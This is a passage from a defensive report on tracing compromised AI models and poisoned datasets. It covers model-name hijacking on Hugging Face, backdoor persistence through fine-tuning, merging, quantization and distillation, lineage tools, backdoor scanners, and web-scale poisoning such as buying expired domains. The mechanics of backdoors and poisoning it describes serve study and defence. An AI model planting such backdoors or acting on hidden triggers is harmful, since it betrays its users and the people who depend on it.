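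A few of those owners, including John Snow Labs and Activepieces, could pass the warning on to many others. John Snow Labs publishes the language-processing library Spark NLP. Activepieces makes a tool for automating office work, mentions the model in its Hugging Face plugin, and publishes container images from the same code. Nguyen and colleagues treat this as the model spreading into software that companies install.

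They may be overstating the exposure. The file they cite is TypeScript code, while the suspected danger is in a pickle file, which Python programs load. The plugin may simply send text to a remote server that runs the model, in which case the container image would contain the model's name but not its weights. The Activepieces maintainers could settle this quickly, so a reporter should ask them before listing the product as affected.

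The Spaces are more urgent because some of these demos load the model directly. If the file were malicious, it would run on the servers that host them. Hugging Face operates those servers and could presumably stop the affected Spaces without waiting for their owners.

The 24 fine-tuned models had 11,925 downloads in total. Each model has its own name, so the reporter would have to repeat the search for every one. The scanner had not checked most of them, so their owners are unlikely to have received a warning from it.

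### Why a name is not enough

A model's full name on Hugging Face consists of an account name and a model name. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that when someone deletes an account, its name becomes available again. Someone else can then register it and publish a different model under the same full name, and programs that load the original model by name will download the replacement. Unit 42 found thousands of public code repositories, including some well-known projects, that referred to models whose account names were available.

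When a model changes owners, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so existing programs keep working and their developers have no reason to update them. If the old account is later deleted and somebody else takes its name, the redirect can stop working and the same programs can receive the new account holder's files without interruption.

This can also affect people who have never used Hugging Face. Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services for running models, offered models whose original accounts no longer existed. Unit 42 registered abandoned names and showed that a replacement model could run code on both services. Kaggle, Google's data-science site, listed vulnerable models too. Customers of these services may not appear in Hugging Face's download records, but they have accounts with the cloud companies, which should be able to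 warn them.

After Unit 42 reported the problem to Google in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose accounts have disappeared and blocking their deployment on Vertex AI. According to Unit 42, anyone who fetches models by name alone is still at risk.

A warning that gives only a model's name may needlessly alarm people who have the genuine model, because the same name can refer to two unrelated models. Unit 42 gives the invented example of DentalAI/toothfAIry, a model that finds cavities in dental images. A clinic that downloaded it before the account changed hands would have the genuine model, and one that downloaded it afterwards would have the attacker's, but both clinics would have the same name in their code.

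### Revisions and hashes

An advisory should therefore also say which revision is affected. Every saved change to a Hugging Face repository has its own identifier, and developers can "pin" a program to one revision so that it always requests that one. Unit 42 recommends pinning and, for important systems, scanning the model and then keeping a private copy. A pinned program will not pick up a replacement later published under the same name. Its code also records which revision the company uses, so checking it against an advisory takes seconds.

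Pinning can also keep a bad model in use. A program pinned to a compromised revision will keep requesting it after the publisher releases a clean one, until somebody edits the code. If the hub has deleted the revision, new installations will fail and someone will notice, but a machine with a saved copy may keep using the compromised model.

File hashes are more useful when a copy came from a mirror or a colleague, because they do not depend on the file's source or name, but they match only exact copies.

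Few developers seem to check hashes or origins in their code. Nguyen and colleagues looked for recurring patterns in 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories and found none that verified a model's hash or source. Some companies may do this before the model reaches the program. By default, Hugging Face's library for loading datasets doesn't compare file checksums, which saves time.

### What a signature adds

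A cryptographic signature connects a set of hashes to a publisher. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool in April 2025. The tool hashes every file in a model and signs the list of hashes. A publisher can sign with a private key or through Sigstore, a free service that records the signature in a public log and ties it to an identity such as an email address. To check a model, the user's copy of the tool recomputes the hashes, compares them with the list and confirms that the expected publisher signed it.

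This would expose most cases of name reuse, because a stranger who took over an old account name could not sign as the previous owner without stealing their key or login. It would also have helped users check files after Hugging Face's breach in July 2026. But users have to know whose signature to expect. The person who imitated OpenAI's privacy filter could have validly signed the fake under their own identity.

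A valid signature shows who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since, but not that they are harmless. A publisher who unknowingly trained a model on poisoned data would still produce a valid signature. Signatures also do not show who has the model, because users check them on their own machines.

Some large publishers have started signing. NVIDIA, for example, began signing the models in its own catalogue in 2025. Signatures help only if users check them, and the code that Nguyen and colleagues studied suggests that checking is not yet common.

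### Bills of materials

A search from outside will always miss private code, but a bill of materials lets companies search for the files themselves. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can both describe AI models. CycloneDX, which the security foundation OWASP maintains, added machine-learning models in version 1.5 in 2023. An entry can include the model's name, version, supplier, hashes and training datasets, and the models it came from. SPDX, a Linux Foundation format, added separate entries for AI models and datasets in version 3.0 in 2024. It can link a model to its datasets with a "trained on" relationship, so a company could look up every listed model that used a particular dataset.

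Suppose a hospital buys software that sorts patients' messages using distilbert-student. If the supplier's bill of materials lists the model's full name, revision and hash, the hospital can identify the product on the day an advisory appears and call the supplier. This works without download records and avoids most of their privacy problems, since neither the hub nor the reporter learns what the hospital uses. It is probably the most promising approach for private companies.

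The hospital's search works only if the supplier has filled in the entry properly. A supplier that used someone else's quantized copy may list only the copy's name and hash, so the hospital would find no match for the original. Many suppliers could not add the missing earlier models if asked, since most of the model users in the survey by Ajibode and colleagues had never traced a model that far back.

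Nguyen and colleagues think AI bills of materials are still at an early stage as a source of security information. They recommend adding machine-readable vulnerability records for models, similar to VEX, a format that suppliers of ordinary software can use to state whether a known flaw affects their product. The hospital needs the bill of materials to learn that the software uses distilbert-student, and the supplier's statement to learn whether the software loads the dangerous file or only sends text to a copy running somewhere else.

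## Which derived models inherit a backdoor, and how can they be traced?

Lineage records can at best identify which models came from a compromised one, not which of them still carry the backdoor, because fine-tuning, merging, quantization and distillation can each weaken it, leave it unchanged or occasionally activate it if it was dormant. To warn the right people, a reporter needs to know what usually survives each step and how to find descendants whose makers never declared a parent model.

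A derived model can be classed as exposed, probably affected or confirmed affected, depending on the evidence. It is exposed if its maker started from the compromised model, merged it in or trained on its outputs. It is probably affected if experiments suggest that backdoors usually survive what the maker did. It is confirmed affected once someone has run it on inputs containing the trigger and seen the hidden behaviour clearly more often than in a comparable clean model. A lineage search alone can only show that a model is exposed.

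### Fine-tuning

Researchers measure a backdoor's survival by its attack success rate, the percentage of inputs containing the trigger that produce the attacker's intended output. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), the best-known early study, Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors that made models write insecure code. The backdoors stayed active through later safety training, as Zhan, Lyu and colleagues report in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026).

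Zhan and colleagues' own experiments had more mixed results. They planted backdoors in three coding models so that each would send a file of credentials to an outside server. They then fine-tuned the models on clean examples of programming work, as an ordinary developer might, and trained them further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving tasks. They repeated the experiment with "hardened" backdoors, which they had strengthened before release to outlast later training.

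| Model size (weights) | Simple backdoor at release | Simple, after fine-tuning | Simple, after reinforcement learning | Hardened, after fine-tuning | Hardened, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Each figure comes from 100 test inputs, so differences of a point or two mean little. Fine-tuning accounted for most of the backdoor removal, and reinforcement learning removed almost none of what remained. The simple and hardened 7-billion-parameter models ended up solving the same share of a standard set of programming tasks (9%), so a developer who measured only performance could not have told them apart. The 30-billion-parameter result is less realistic because planting the simple backdoor cut the share of tasks that model solved from 33.7%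 to 6.7%, and many developers would have rejected such a damaged model.

A success rate of 7% is still dangerous in an agent that reads many files. If the agent encounters the trigger 20 times, with an independent 7% chance of it working each time, the attack has about a 77% chance of succeeding at least once. A low rate also makes the backdoor easy to miss. Someone who tries a known trigger ten times would miss the backdoor about half the time, and would need 42 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. An advisory that gives users a trigger to test should therefore say how many times to try it.

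*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports larger differences between kinds of backdoor. The study fine-tuned three smaller models on clean examples of the task the attacker had targeted. The success rate of a simple backdoor fell from 46% to zero in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 87% to 4% in a 1-billion-parameter model, but only from 100% to 70% in a 0.5-billion-parameter model. Backdoors made by editing the weights directly were weaker at release, at 49% to 69%, but still worked on 51% to 55% of inputs after a further round of training on mathematics and programming. A hardened backdoor stayed at 99% or 100% throughout.

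Developers often mix some of the old training data into the new so that the model keeps its existing skills. This good practice can also preserve a backdoor. When Cui and colleagues did this in the second round, the hardened backdoor stayed at 100%. When they left the old data out, the backdoor fell to 67%, but the model's accuracy on the original task also fell, from about 88% to 81%.

Other recent studies also find that fine-tuning does not reliably remove backdoors. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) reports that backdoors in 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models survived extensive training on clean data. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a backdoor still worked about 40% of the time after the model was fine-tuned on the unrelated task of sorting news articles. The model sorted them almost as well as one fine-tuned from a clean base (91.55% against 91.68%), so its performance on the task would have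 given its owner no reason to suspect a backdoor.

A reporter will rarely know whether an attacker hardened a backdoor, so it is sensible to treat fine-tuned descendants as probably affected until somebody tests them, even though many simple backdoors will have faded.

### Merging and quantization

Merging can dilute a backdoor. According to *BadJudge* (2025), a study of models that grade other models' answers, averaging a compromised model with another at equal weight weakens the backdoor considerably. But attackers can plan for merging. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) describes two earlier attacks, one on image models and one on language models, that kept high success rates after merging.

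*Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) presents a backdoor that stays dormant in the uploaded model until someone merges that model with another. Fine-tuning the merged model brought the attack's success rate below 25%, but other clean-up methods left it above 80% with one way of merging. Testing the parent model and finding nothing therefore doesn't rule out a backdoor in the merged model.

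Quantization changes only the precision of a model's weights, but whether a backdoor survives it depends on the model and the precision. *Quantization Blindspots* (Pandey and Ye, 2025) found that a simple backdoor in image classifiers still worked more than 99% of the time at 8-bit precision and more than 90% at 4-bit. Results are less consistent for models that handle both images and text. *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) reports a backdoor that worked 96% of the time at 4 bits and not at all at 8 bits, although 8-bit compression is milder. In other models, compression removed the backdoor but also left the model useless.

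An attacker can also design a backdoor to appear only in compressed (quantized) copies of a model. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) found that some of these backdoors carried over from one compression method to another, while others almost disappeared. The uncompressed language models lost 4 to 7 points on a standard knowledge test, which a strict buyer might notice. Two quantized copies of the same model can behave differently, so an advisory should list which copies someone has tested. Quantized copies of an ordinary backdoored model are probably affected, but a clean result on the uncompressed parent does not show that its copies are safe.

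### Distillation and subliminal learning

In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested whether distillation can pass a backdoor from the original model (the teacher) to the new one (the student). They planted a harmless backdoor, a fixed refusal, in teachers from three model families. They then trained smaller students on each teacher's answers to 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the trigger. The table shows how often teacher and student refused when the trigger was present.

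| Teacher and student | Trigger always at the end of the prompt | Trigger at random places |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 3 billion to 0.5 billion | 99.5% → 95.0% | 96.3% → 16.1% |
| Llama, 3 billion to 1 billion | 100% → 96.9% | 99.5% → 47.4% |
| Gemma, 4 billion to 1 billion | 99.7% → 97.4% | 99.9% → 79.2% |

When no training prompt contained the trigger, the students inherited no measurable backdoor. This should partly reassure a developer who distilled an unknown teacher on prompts that no attacker could influence. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) also found that existing backdoors do not reliably pass through distillation, but it introduced one that does. *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026) studied a variant in which the teacher corrects text that the student writes, and found that triggers in 0.5% of inputs were enough to transfer the backdoor. Filtering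 out the teacher's most anomalous corrections suppressed the transfer.

Sumit and colleagues also trained students without a teacher. These students saw the same prompts with human-written answers, plus the refusal on the 150 triggered prompts. The Llama and Gemma students still learned the end-of-prompt backdoor and refused on 87% to 93% of triggered inputs. A backdoor in a distilled model may therefore come from its training data, and an investigator who looks only at the teacher could blame the wrong party.

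Models can also pass traits to other models through seemingly unrelated training data, an effect called subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the original experiments by Cloud and colleagues (2025), who gave a teacher model a trait, such as a love of cats, and had it answer unrelated requests, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. A student model trained on these answers could pick up the trait, even though the numbers had no reference to cats. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites later work in which backdoors passed between models the same way.

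Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student shared a base model, but not when they started from different weights. Researchers now disagree about how strict this condition is. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that teacher and student must start from the same weights, because the signal depends on quirks of those weights, and notes that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the answers destroys it. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) varied the starting weights, training data, size and architecture, and concludes that none has to match.

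The second paper has more direct evidence, although its models had not yet been trained into chat assistants. For tracing, a shared base model makes inheritance more likely, but a different base does not rule it out. The reassuring result from Sumit and colleagues does not cover students that share a base model with their teacher, because none of the students they tested did. Searching such a student's training data for the trigger is not enough to rule out an inherited backdoor.

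### Declared parents

Tracing usually starts with the parent model that the uploader declared, but most models on Hugging Face reportedly have no declared parent, and nobody verifies the declarations. Nguyen and colleagues relied on these declarations to find 419 fine-tuned descendants of the models they flagged, so the real number could be much higher.

Methods meant to predict lineage can depend on the same declarations. In *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark*, Podstawski (2026) examined HuggingBench, a test collection built from a December 2024 copy of Hugging Face's records. Podstawski found that, on the task of predicting which base model a derived model came from, reading the derived model's card did nearly as well as the best published method. Reading the card would give no answer if it were blank and a wrong answer if it were false.

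Uploaders also often leave out how they made a model. In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) found this information missing for more than half of the models they studied. They trained software to predict it from the repository's tags and the names of the settings in its configuration file, without reading any weights. For 317,133 language models, this raised the number of lineage chains with traceable methods from 31,795 to 131,788. A reporter could use the predicted methods to decide which exposed models to test first, for example by putting quantized copies ahead of heavily fine-tuned ones. The software does not predict a missing parent, though, so it cannot add an undeclared descendant to the list.

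### Comparing weights

If a model's weights are public, they usually give better evidence of its parentage than its model card does. Fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly, so a fine-tuned model stays close to its parent, while separately trained models look unrelated even if they have the same architecture. *modelDNA* describes a tool that compares weights sampled from the same positions in each model. It reads about 100 to 300 MB of a model that is around 15 GB in full, and takes about two minutes on an ordinary computer. A 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 for similarity to its parent, where 1 means identical, and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

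The tool combines this score with three others. One compares how widely the weights vary in each layer, another compares small sets of weights that the tool reads in full, and the last compares mathematical properties that survive certain attempts to disguise a copy. A statistical model turns the four scores into a probability. The tool reports a match at 90% or above and treats anything between 50% and 90% as suggestive.

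In tests on real models with documented parents, the tool identified the right parent from eight candidates in all 13 scored cases. It also made no false matches in 107 comparisons between unrelated models. These results are good, but the test was so small that, at 95% confidence, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 2.8%, and the tool could still be missing one descendant in five.

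The test also provides little evidence that the tool can distinguish a backdoored model's children from other models in the same family, a common problem in tracing a backdoor. Its 107 comparisons excluded wrong parents from the right family, such as a different version of Mistral, because they are related to the model. If someone publishes a backdoored fine-tune of Mistral 7B, its children will resemble it closely, but so will innocent models that other people fine-tuned from the original Mistral. No one has measured how often the tool would confuse the two groups. However, it does report a tie when two candidates from one family have nearly equal probabilities.

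The tool can also estimate how much each model on a list of candidates contributed to a merged model. For one merge with published proportions of 36%, 34% and 30%, it estimated 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%. An investigator could use this to check whether a merged model contains much of a compromised one. But the list has to be complete. When a test left out a model's real parent, the tool attributed 44% of the model to a grandparent.

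The tool misses several kinds of derived model. It cannot read repositories that contain only PyTorch's older .bin files, and it found no match for a model whose makers had expanded it from 32 to 48 layers. Someone who deliberately rearranges the weights can defeat three of its four signals. It also cannot trace distilled models, because a student model has none of its teacher's weights.

### Comparing likelihoods

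If a model is available only through an online service, an investigator has to work from its outputs. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) uses log-likelihoods, which measure how probable a text is according to a model. Fine-tuning a model raises the log-likelihoods of the training examples, and models derived from it tend to inherit the increase.

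Suppose model A was trained on mathematics problems, and model B does about as well as A on those problems but much better on translation. B was probably made by fine-tuning A on translation. If B did better on translation but worse on mathematics, it would more likely be a sibling of A that was never trained on those problems.

The researchers turn this into a score for every possible parent f and child m. For each task, they calculate the average change in log-likelihood from f to m and then sort the changes from largest to smallest:

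s(f → m) = δ₁ − max(δ₂, |δₘᵢₙ|)

Here δ₁ is the largest change, δ₂ the second largest and δₘᵢₙ the lowest, which is negative if m does worse than f on some task. A true parent should give one large rise and almost no other change, and so have a high score. An algorithm then chooses the family tree with the highest total score.

Ogawa and colleagues tested the method on 25 family trees they had built, each with seven or nine models. It found the right parent for 74% of models when they supplied the actual training examples, and for 56% when they supplied similar examples not used in training. A simpler method that compares only the models' outputs scored 62% and 51%, and guessing would score about 17% in a seven-model tree. An outsider tracing a backdoor would seldom have the training examples, so 56% is the more relevant figure. Accuracy also varied widely between trees. In those that began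 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the new method was right only 23% of the time without the training examples, against 57% for the simpler one.

These results also depend on favourable conditions that an investigator would usually lack on a public hub. The researchers specified which model was the root and which tasks the others had trained on, and the trees had no missing members and no merges. When they compared the weights of the same models instead, they recovered every parent-child link in every tree, but not which model in each pair was the parent.

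| Evidence | Needs the weights? | What it can show | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared parent | No | A named parent | Blank or false declarations |
| Configuration files and tags (Ajibode and colleagues) | No | How someone made a model | Does not identify the parent |
| Weight similarity (*modelDNA*) | Yes | The likeliest ancestor among known candidates | Distilled models; close relatives |
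| Log-likelihoods (Ogawa and colleagues) | No, but the service must return probabilities for supplied text | The likeliest parent in a small, complete family | Merges; unknown tasks or missing models |
| Similarity of outputs | No | Whether models are related | Cannot tell parent from child |

### Searching three million repositories

When even a very accurate lineage test is used to search a whole hub for a few models, most of the models it flags are false positives. Suppose that 100 of 3 million repositories descend from a backdoored model, and that the test detects 95 of them with a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It also flags about 3,000 unrelated models, so only about 3% of its roughly 3,095 flags are correct.

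The search is still useful, because 3,095 models are much easier to examine than 3 million. An investigator can also narrow it first by excluding repositories that have the wrong architecture or appeared before the backdoored model. If only 30,000 remain, the same test flags about 30 unrelated models, and 76% of its flags are correct. That percentage may be optimistic, since models with the same architecture are more likely to be relatives that the test mistakes for descendants.

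A false-positive rate of 0.1% is also hard to demonstrate. It would take about 3,000 comparisons between unrelated models without an error, and *modelDNA* reports 107. Those comparisons cannot rule out a true rate of 2.8%, at which a search of the whole hub would flag about 84,000 unrelated models.

A lineage match is therefore a good reason to examine a model or ask its owner about it, but it is too weak to support a public warning that names the model. A mistaken warning could drive users away from an innocent developer and lead to a legal claim against the reporter. Even a correct match shows only that the model was exposed to the backdoor, which may since have faded.

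### What backdoor scanners can confirm

A backdoor is easiest to confirm when someone knows the trigger. The tester runs the suspect model on the same inputs with the trigger, without it, and with harmless strings of similar length in its place. The harmless strings are needed because a model may react to anything unusual. The Qwen teachers that Sumit and colleagues trained with the trigger at the end of the input refused 99.5% of triggered inputs, but also 99% of inputs that ended in another two-letter string.

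The tester should also try the trigger at several positions in the prompt. The Gemma teachers from the same experiment responded to a trigger in the middle of the prompt between 44% and 89% of the time, but their students did so only 10% to 14% of the time. When the trigger came at the end, the students refused 85% to 88% of inputs. Someone who tested the trigger only in the middle could have wrongly concluded that distillation had removed most of the backdoor.

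If nobody knows the trigger, a scanner has to find it or detect some other trace of the backdoor. Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack looks for triggers in text that the suspect model generates without a prompt, because models sometimes reproduce pieces of their training data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises its results on models of up to 14 billion weights. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that always produced the same output, and flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false-positive rate could be as high as 21%. That rate matters much less when such a scanner recovers a working trigger, because the tester can check the trigger directly.

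The approach may work poorly when the trigger is a topic rather than a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the first step on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it.

Other scanners compare a fine-tuned model with its base and look for suspicious changes in the weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports a method that detected all 50 backdoored models in one experiment. It also flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a slower rate than the others. After the researchers corrected for the training rate, the method flagged none of the six. They tested the correction on the same models, so its performance on new ones is uncertain, and six clean models are too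 few to establish a low false-positive rate.

Scanners of this type need the right base model. Ogawa and colleagues note that another recent detector, by Zhong and Raghunathan, also uses the base model's weights and performs worse without them. An inherited backdoor is already in the immediate parent, so it largely cancels out when the two models are compared. The investigator has to compare the model with a clean ancestor instead, which requires knowing its correct lineage. If the attacker trained the original model from scratch, there may be no clean ancestor.

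A scanner without a clean reference model has to give more cautious results. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes one such scanner, which its developers first tested on three backdoored and five clean models. It labelled clean models "suspicious" rather than "clean" because it found anomalies in them but no malicious action. The developers have not established its false-alarm rate on models in general. A "suspicious" label may justify further tests, but it is not enough reason for users to abandon a working product.

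Compression makes scanning harder still. Pandey and Ye ran five detectors on backdoored image classifiers and found that the overall detection rate fell from 20% at full precision to zero at 8 bits. The drop was only 20 percentage points because the detectors already missed most backdoors before compression, and the experiment did not cover language models. A developer who has only a compressed copy should still try to scan the uncompressed original, and should test the copy their product uses with any known trigger.

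## How can models trained on a poisoned dataset be found?

Two models trained on the same poisoned dataset may have different developers, different architectures and no weights in common, so the weight comparisons that expose an undeclared fine-tune cannot link them. An investigator has to find out what data each model was trained on. The developer may have records of this, but outsiders usually have only the finished model and whatever the developer has published about its training.

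### How datasets lose their names

Developers rarely train on a published dataset without changing it. They filter out some examples, translate or rewrite others, mix in more datasets and often publish the result under a new name. Filtering changes the hash of the whole file, and translation changes the hash of every example, but poisoned examples may remain after both.

Li, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Roots*, tried to reconstruct these connections for datasets used in post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. They started with 83 popular text datasets. AI agents read each dataset's Hugging Face page, papers, code repositories and blog posts, identified the datasets used to build it, and repeated the search for each of those. The agents also matched informal names to full Hugging Face names and discarded impossible links, such as a source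 released after the dataset supposedly built from it. Experts reviewed the links with the weakest support. The final map contains 430 datasets and 971 links between them.

The map shows how examples can reach a dataset without its makers choosing them. The makers of Caco-1.3M, a collection of mathematics problems, did not add the Omni-Math test questions directly, but 37.95% of those questions entered through sources that already contained them. These were ordinary test questions, but poisoned examples could enter the same way. Overlapping sources can also add the same examples more than once, and Li and colleagues found that this made 46.48% of open-instruct-v1 redundant.

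The method depends on what dataset makers wrote down. It can find a source that someone mentioned only in a blog post, but not one that nobody mentioned. It links datasets only to other datasets, so a reporter would still have to find the models trained on each one.

### Lists of links

Some large datasets, such as LAION-5B, are lists of links, and each user downloads the images separately. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that two people who use the same list can therefore get different data. Domain names expire, and whoever buys one controls what later users download from it. The researchers estimated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two lists with hundreds of millions of links.

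To see whether people still downloaded such old lists, they bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests, without supplying any images. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker in their position could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for signs of an earlier attack of this kind and found none. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) lists attacks on Wikipedia and LAION in 2023 among real-world cases of poisoning, probably referring to this work. However, Carlini and colleagues poisoned only their own local copies.

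An investigator therefore can't tell from a list's version number alone whether a developer is exposed. If a domain changed hands in April, a developer who downloaded its images in March has clean copies, but one who used the same list in June may have poisoned ones. The investigator needs the date of each download and, ideally, a hash of every image received.

Wikipedia, by contrast, publishes fixed copies of the encyclopedia on a regular schedule. A malicious edit made just before Wikipedia makes a copy stays in that copy, even if an editor reverts it minutes later and the live page looks clean. Such an edit is easier to trace because a developer can state exactly which copy they used and anyone can examine it.

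This has partly improved since 2023. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six of the datasets began publishing hashes of the images themselves, and the most popular download tool gained an option to check them. But three large datasets released after the paper first appeared (MMC4, RefinedWeb and OBELISC) did not include such hashes.

Checking hashes at download can also discard much of a dataset. Of 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original. Most of the changes were probably harmless, since websites routinely resize and re-encode pictures, but a developer who insisted on exact matches would lose two-thirds of the dataset.

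For tracing, a developer can keep the changed images and record the hash of each image they received. The hashes for five billion images would take up about 160 GB, compared with several hundred terabytes for the images themselves.

### How few poisoned documents are enough

A study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute gives good reason to think that a poisoned dataset can do harm even if it made up a tiny part of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Each size normally received about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, so the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random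 positions and trained each combination three times. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the usual amount of clean text.

The poisoned documents taught a model to write gibberish after a trigger. The researchers measured how much the trigger increased the perplexity of the model's text, which is how unpredictable the text is. An increase of 50 means noticeably garbled text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 did not produce a working backdoor. In the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

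Two further experiments suggest that this isn't limited to gibberish. In one, the researchers continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion weights so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. In the other, they fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion weights to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. In both experiments, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

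The figure of 250 is still not a general threshold. Producing gibberish is a simple, easily measured behaviour, and a backdoor that makes an agent take a harmful action in a particular situation may need more examples. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, survive realistic post-training. They found that further clean training slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. They also did not train any model with more than 13 billion weights from scratch.

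A dataset with only 100 poisoned examples isn't safe either. Souly and colleagues cite earlier work in which 100 were enough when added during fine-tuning. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 of about 400 million training images and made a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time.

An investigator should therefore estimate how many poisoned examples a model saw, and give much less weight to what share of the training data they made up. If a dataset contains N poisoned examples and a developer used a random fraction f of it, the expected number is N × f. A developer who took 5% of a dataset with 5,000 poisoned documents probably trained on about 250 of them. That number is the same whether the dataset supplied half the training mix or a thousandth of it. Duplicates and repeated passes over the data may raise the effective number.

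### Training records

A developer's own records, if detailed enough, are the best way to establish whether a model was trained on poisoned data. "We used version 4" is a good start if each version has a fixed identifier, as revisions on Hugging Face do. But it doesn't show which examples the developer filtered out, so developers should also record the identifiers of the ones they kept. These identifiers are more useful than hashes because they can stay the same when someone translates or rewrites the text.

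A record of the order in which data was used in training is also useful. If the first poisoned example came two-thirds of the way through training, every checkpoint saved before that point is unaffected by the poisoned examples in this dataset. The developer could restart from the last of these checkpoints, which would take much less compute than retraining from scratch.

Outsiders have to trust these records. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) points out that disclosures about training data are hard to verify without access to the entire dataset. Lohn warned in 2021 that someone could publish a clean dataset alongside a model they had trained on a malicious one. An honest developer's records can also be wrong, for example because a colleague reused an old copy of the dataset from a shared drive. Records are good enough for a company deciding whether to warn its customers,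 but a customer who doesn't trust the company needs other evidence.

### Statistical tests on the finished model

Without records, an investigator can look for traces of the data in the model's behaviour. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) describes an early test that uses access to a model to try to determine whether a given example was in its training data. Models tend to make more accurate or more confident predictions on examples they were trained on, and Shokri and colleagues trained a second model to recognise the difference. Dataset inference extends the test from one example to a whole collection.

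*On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that such tests often flagged examples that were merely similar to something in the training data. This is a serious weakness in poisoning cases, because the clean and poisoned versions of a dataset may be almost identical apart from the poisoned examples, and those may be lightly altered copies of clean ones. A test might correctly detect that a model was trained on the dataset but fail to show which version.

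Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic objection in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. The false-positive rate that matters is the chance that the test would give a positive result if the developer had trained the same model without the example. Measuring it would require training that other model, probably many times, and outsiders have neither the data nor the money. Error rates from laboratory experiments, in which researchers control the training data, therefore do not carry over to a commercial model.

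Investigators usually try to get around this by running the test on text written after the model's training ended, which cannot have been in the training data. But newer text mentions newer events, so the test may only be distinguishing old text from new. Zhang and colleagues also give an example of how far off the resulting estimate of the false-positive rate can be. Suppose a model that was not trained on a particular document still has a low error on it half the time, purely because of randomness in training, and has a high error on every other document it was not trained on. A test that treats low error as proof of training has a false-positive rate of 50% for that document, but checking the test on other documents would give a rate of zero.

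Another approach is to compare a published text with its unpublished drafts. This also fails, because other people quote and discuss the published text, and the model may have learned from those quotes and discussions.

These objections are convincing if someone wants to prove in court that a company used certain data. Deciding which of 50 developers to contact first requires much less certainty, so a doubtful test may be good enough, though a negative result should not rule out any developer.

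### Planted markers

Zhang and colleagues do accept tests that use markers planted in advance. Before releasing the data, the publisher picks a marker at random from a large set of possibilities X and adds it to the text. An investigator later ranks all the possibilities by how well the model predicts them, and counts the test as positive if the real marker is among the top k. For a model that never saw the marker, the false-positive rate is then

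FPR ≤ k / |X|

where |X| is the number of possibilities. A random nine-digit number has a billion possible values. If the test counts the top 1,000 as positive, the chance of a false positive is at most one in a million. This works without training a second model because the publisher chose the marker at random and independently of the model's training.

A dataset publisher could put a different set of markers in each version to distinguish a model trained on version 4 from one trained on version 5. The publisher would have to do this before anyone knew of a compromise. A developer's filters might remove markers made of random digits, and a model may not memorise a number that appears only once or twice in its training data. A missing marker is therefore weak evidence that a model was not trained on the poisoned version.

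An attacker's trigger can sometimes serve as a marker of models trained on the poisoned dataset. If the trigger is an odd string of characters, an investigator can compare the model's response to it with its responses to thousands of random strings. If the response to the trigger stands out from all the others, that would be strong evidence that the model learned the trigger from poisoned data. The comparison is strictly valid only if the attacker also chose the trigger at random, which nobody can check.

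### Cryptographic proofs

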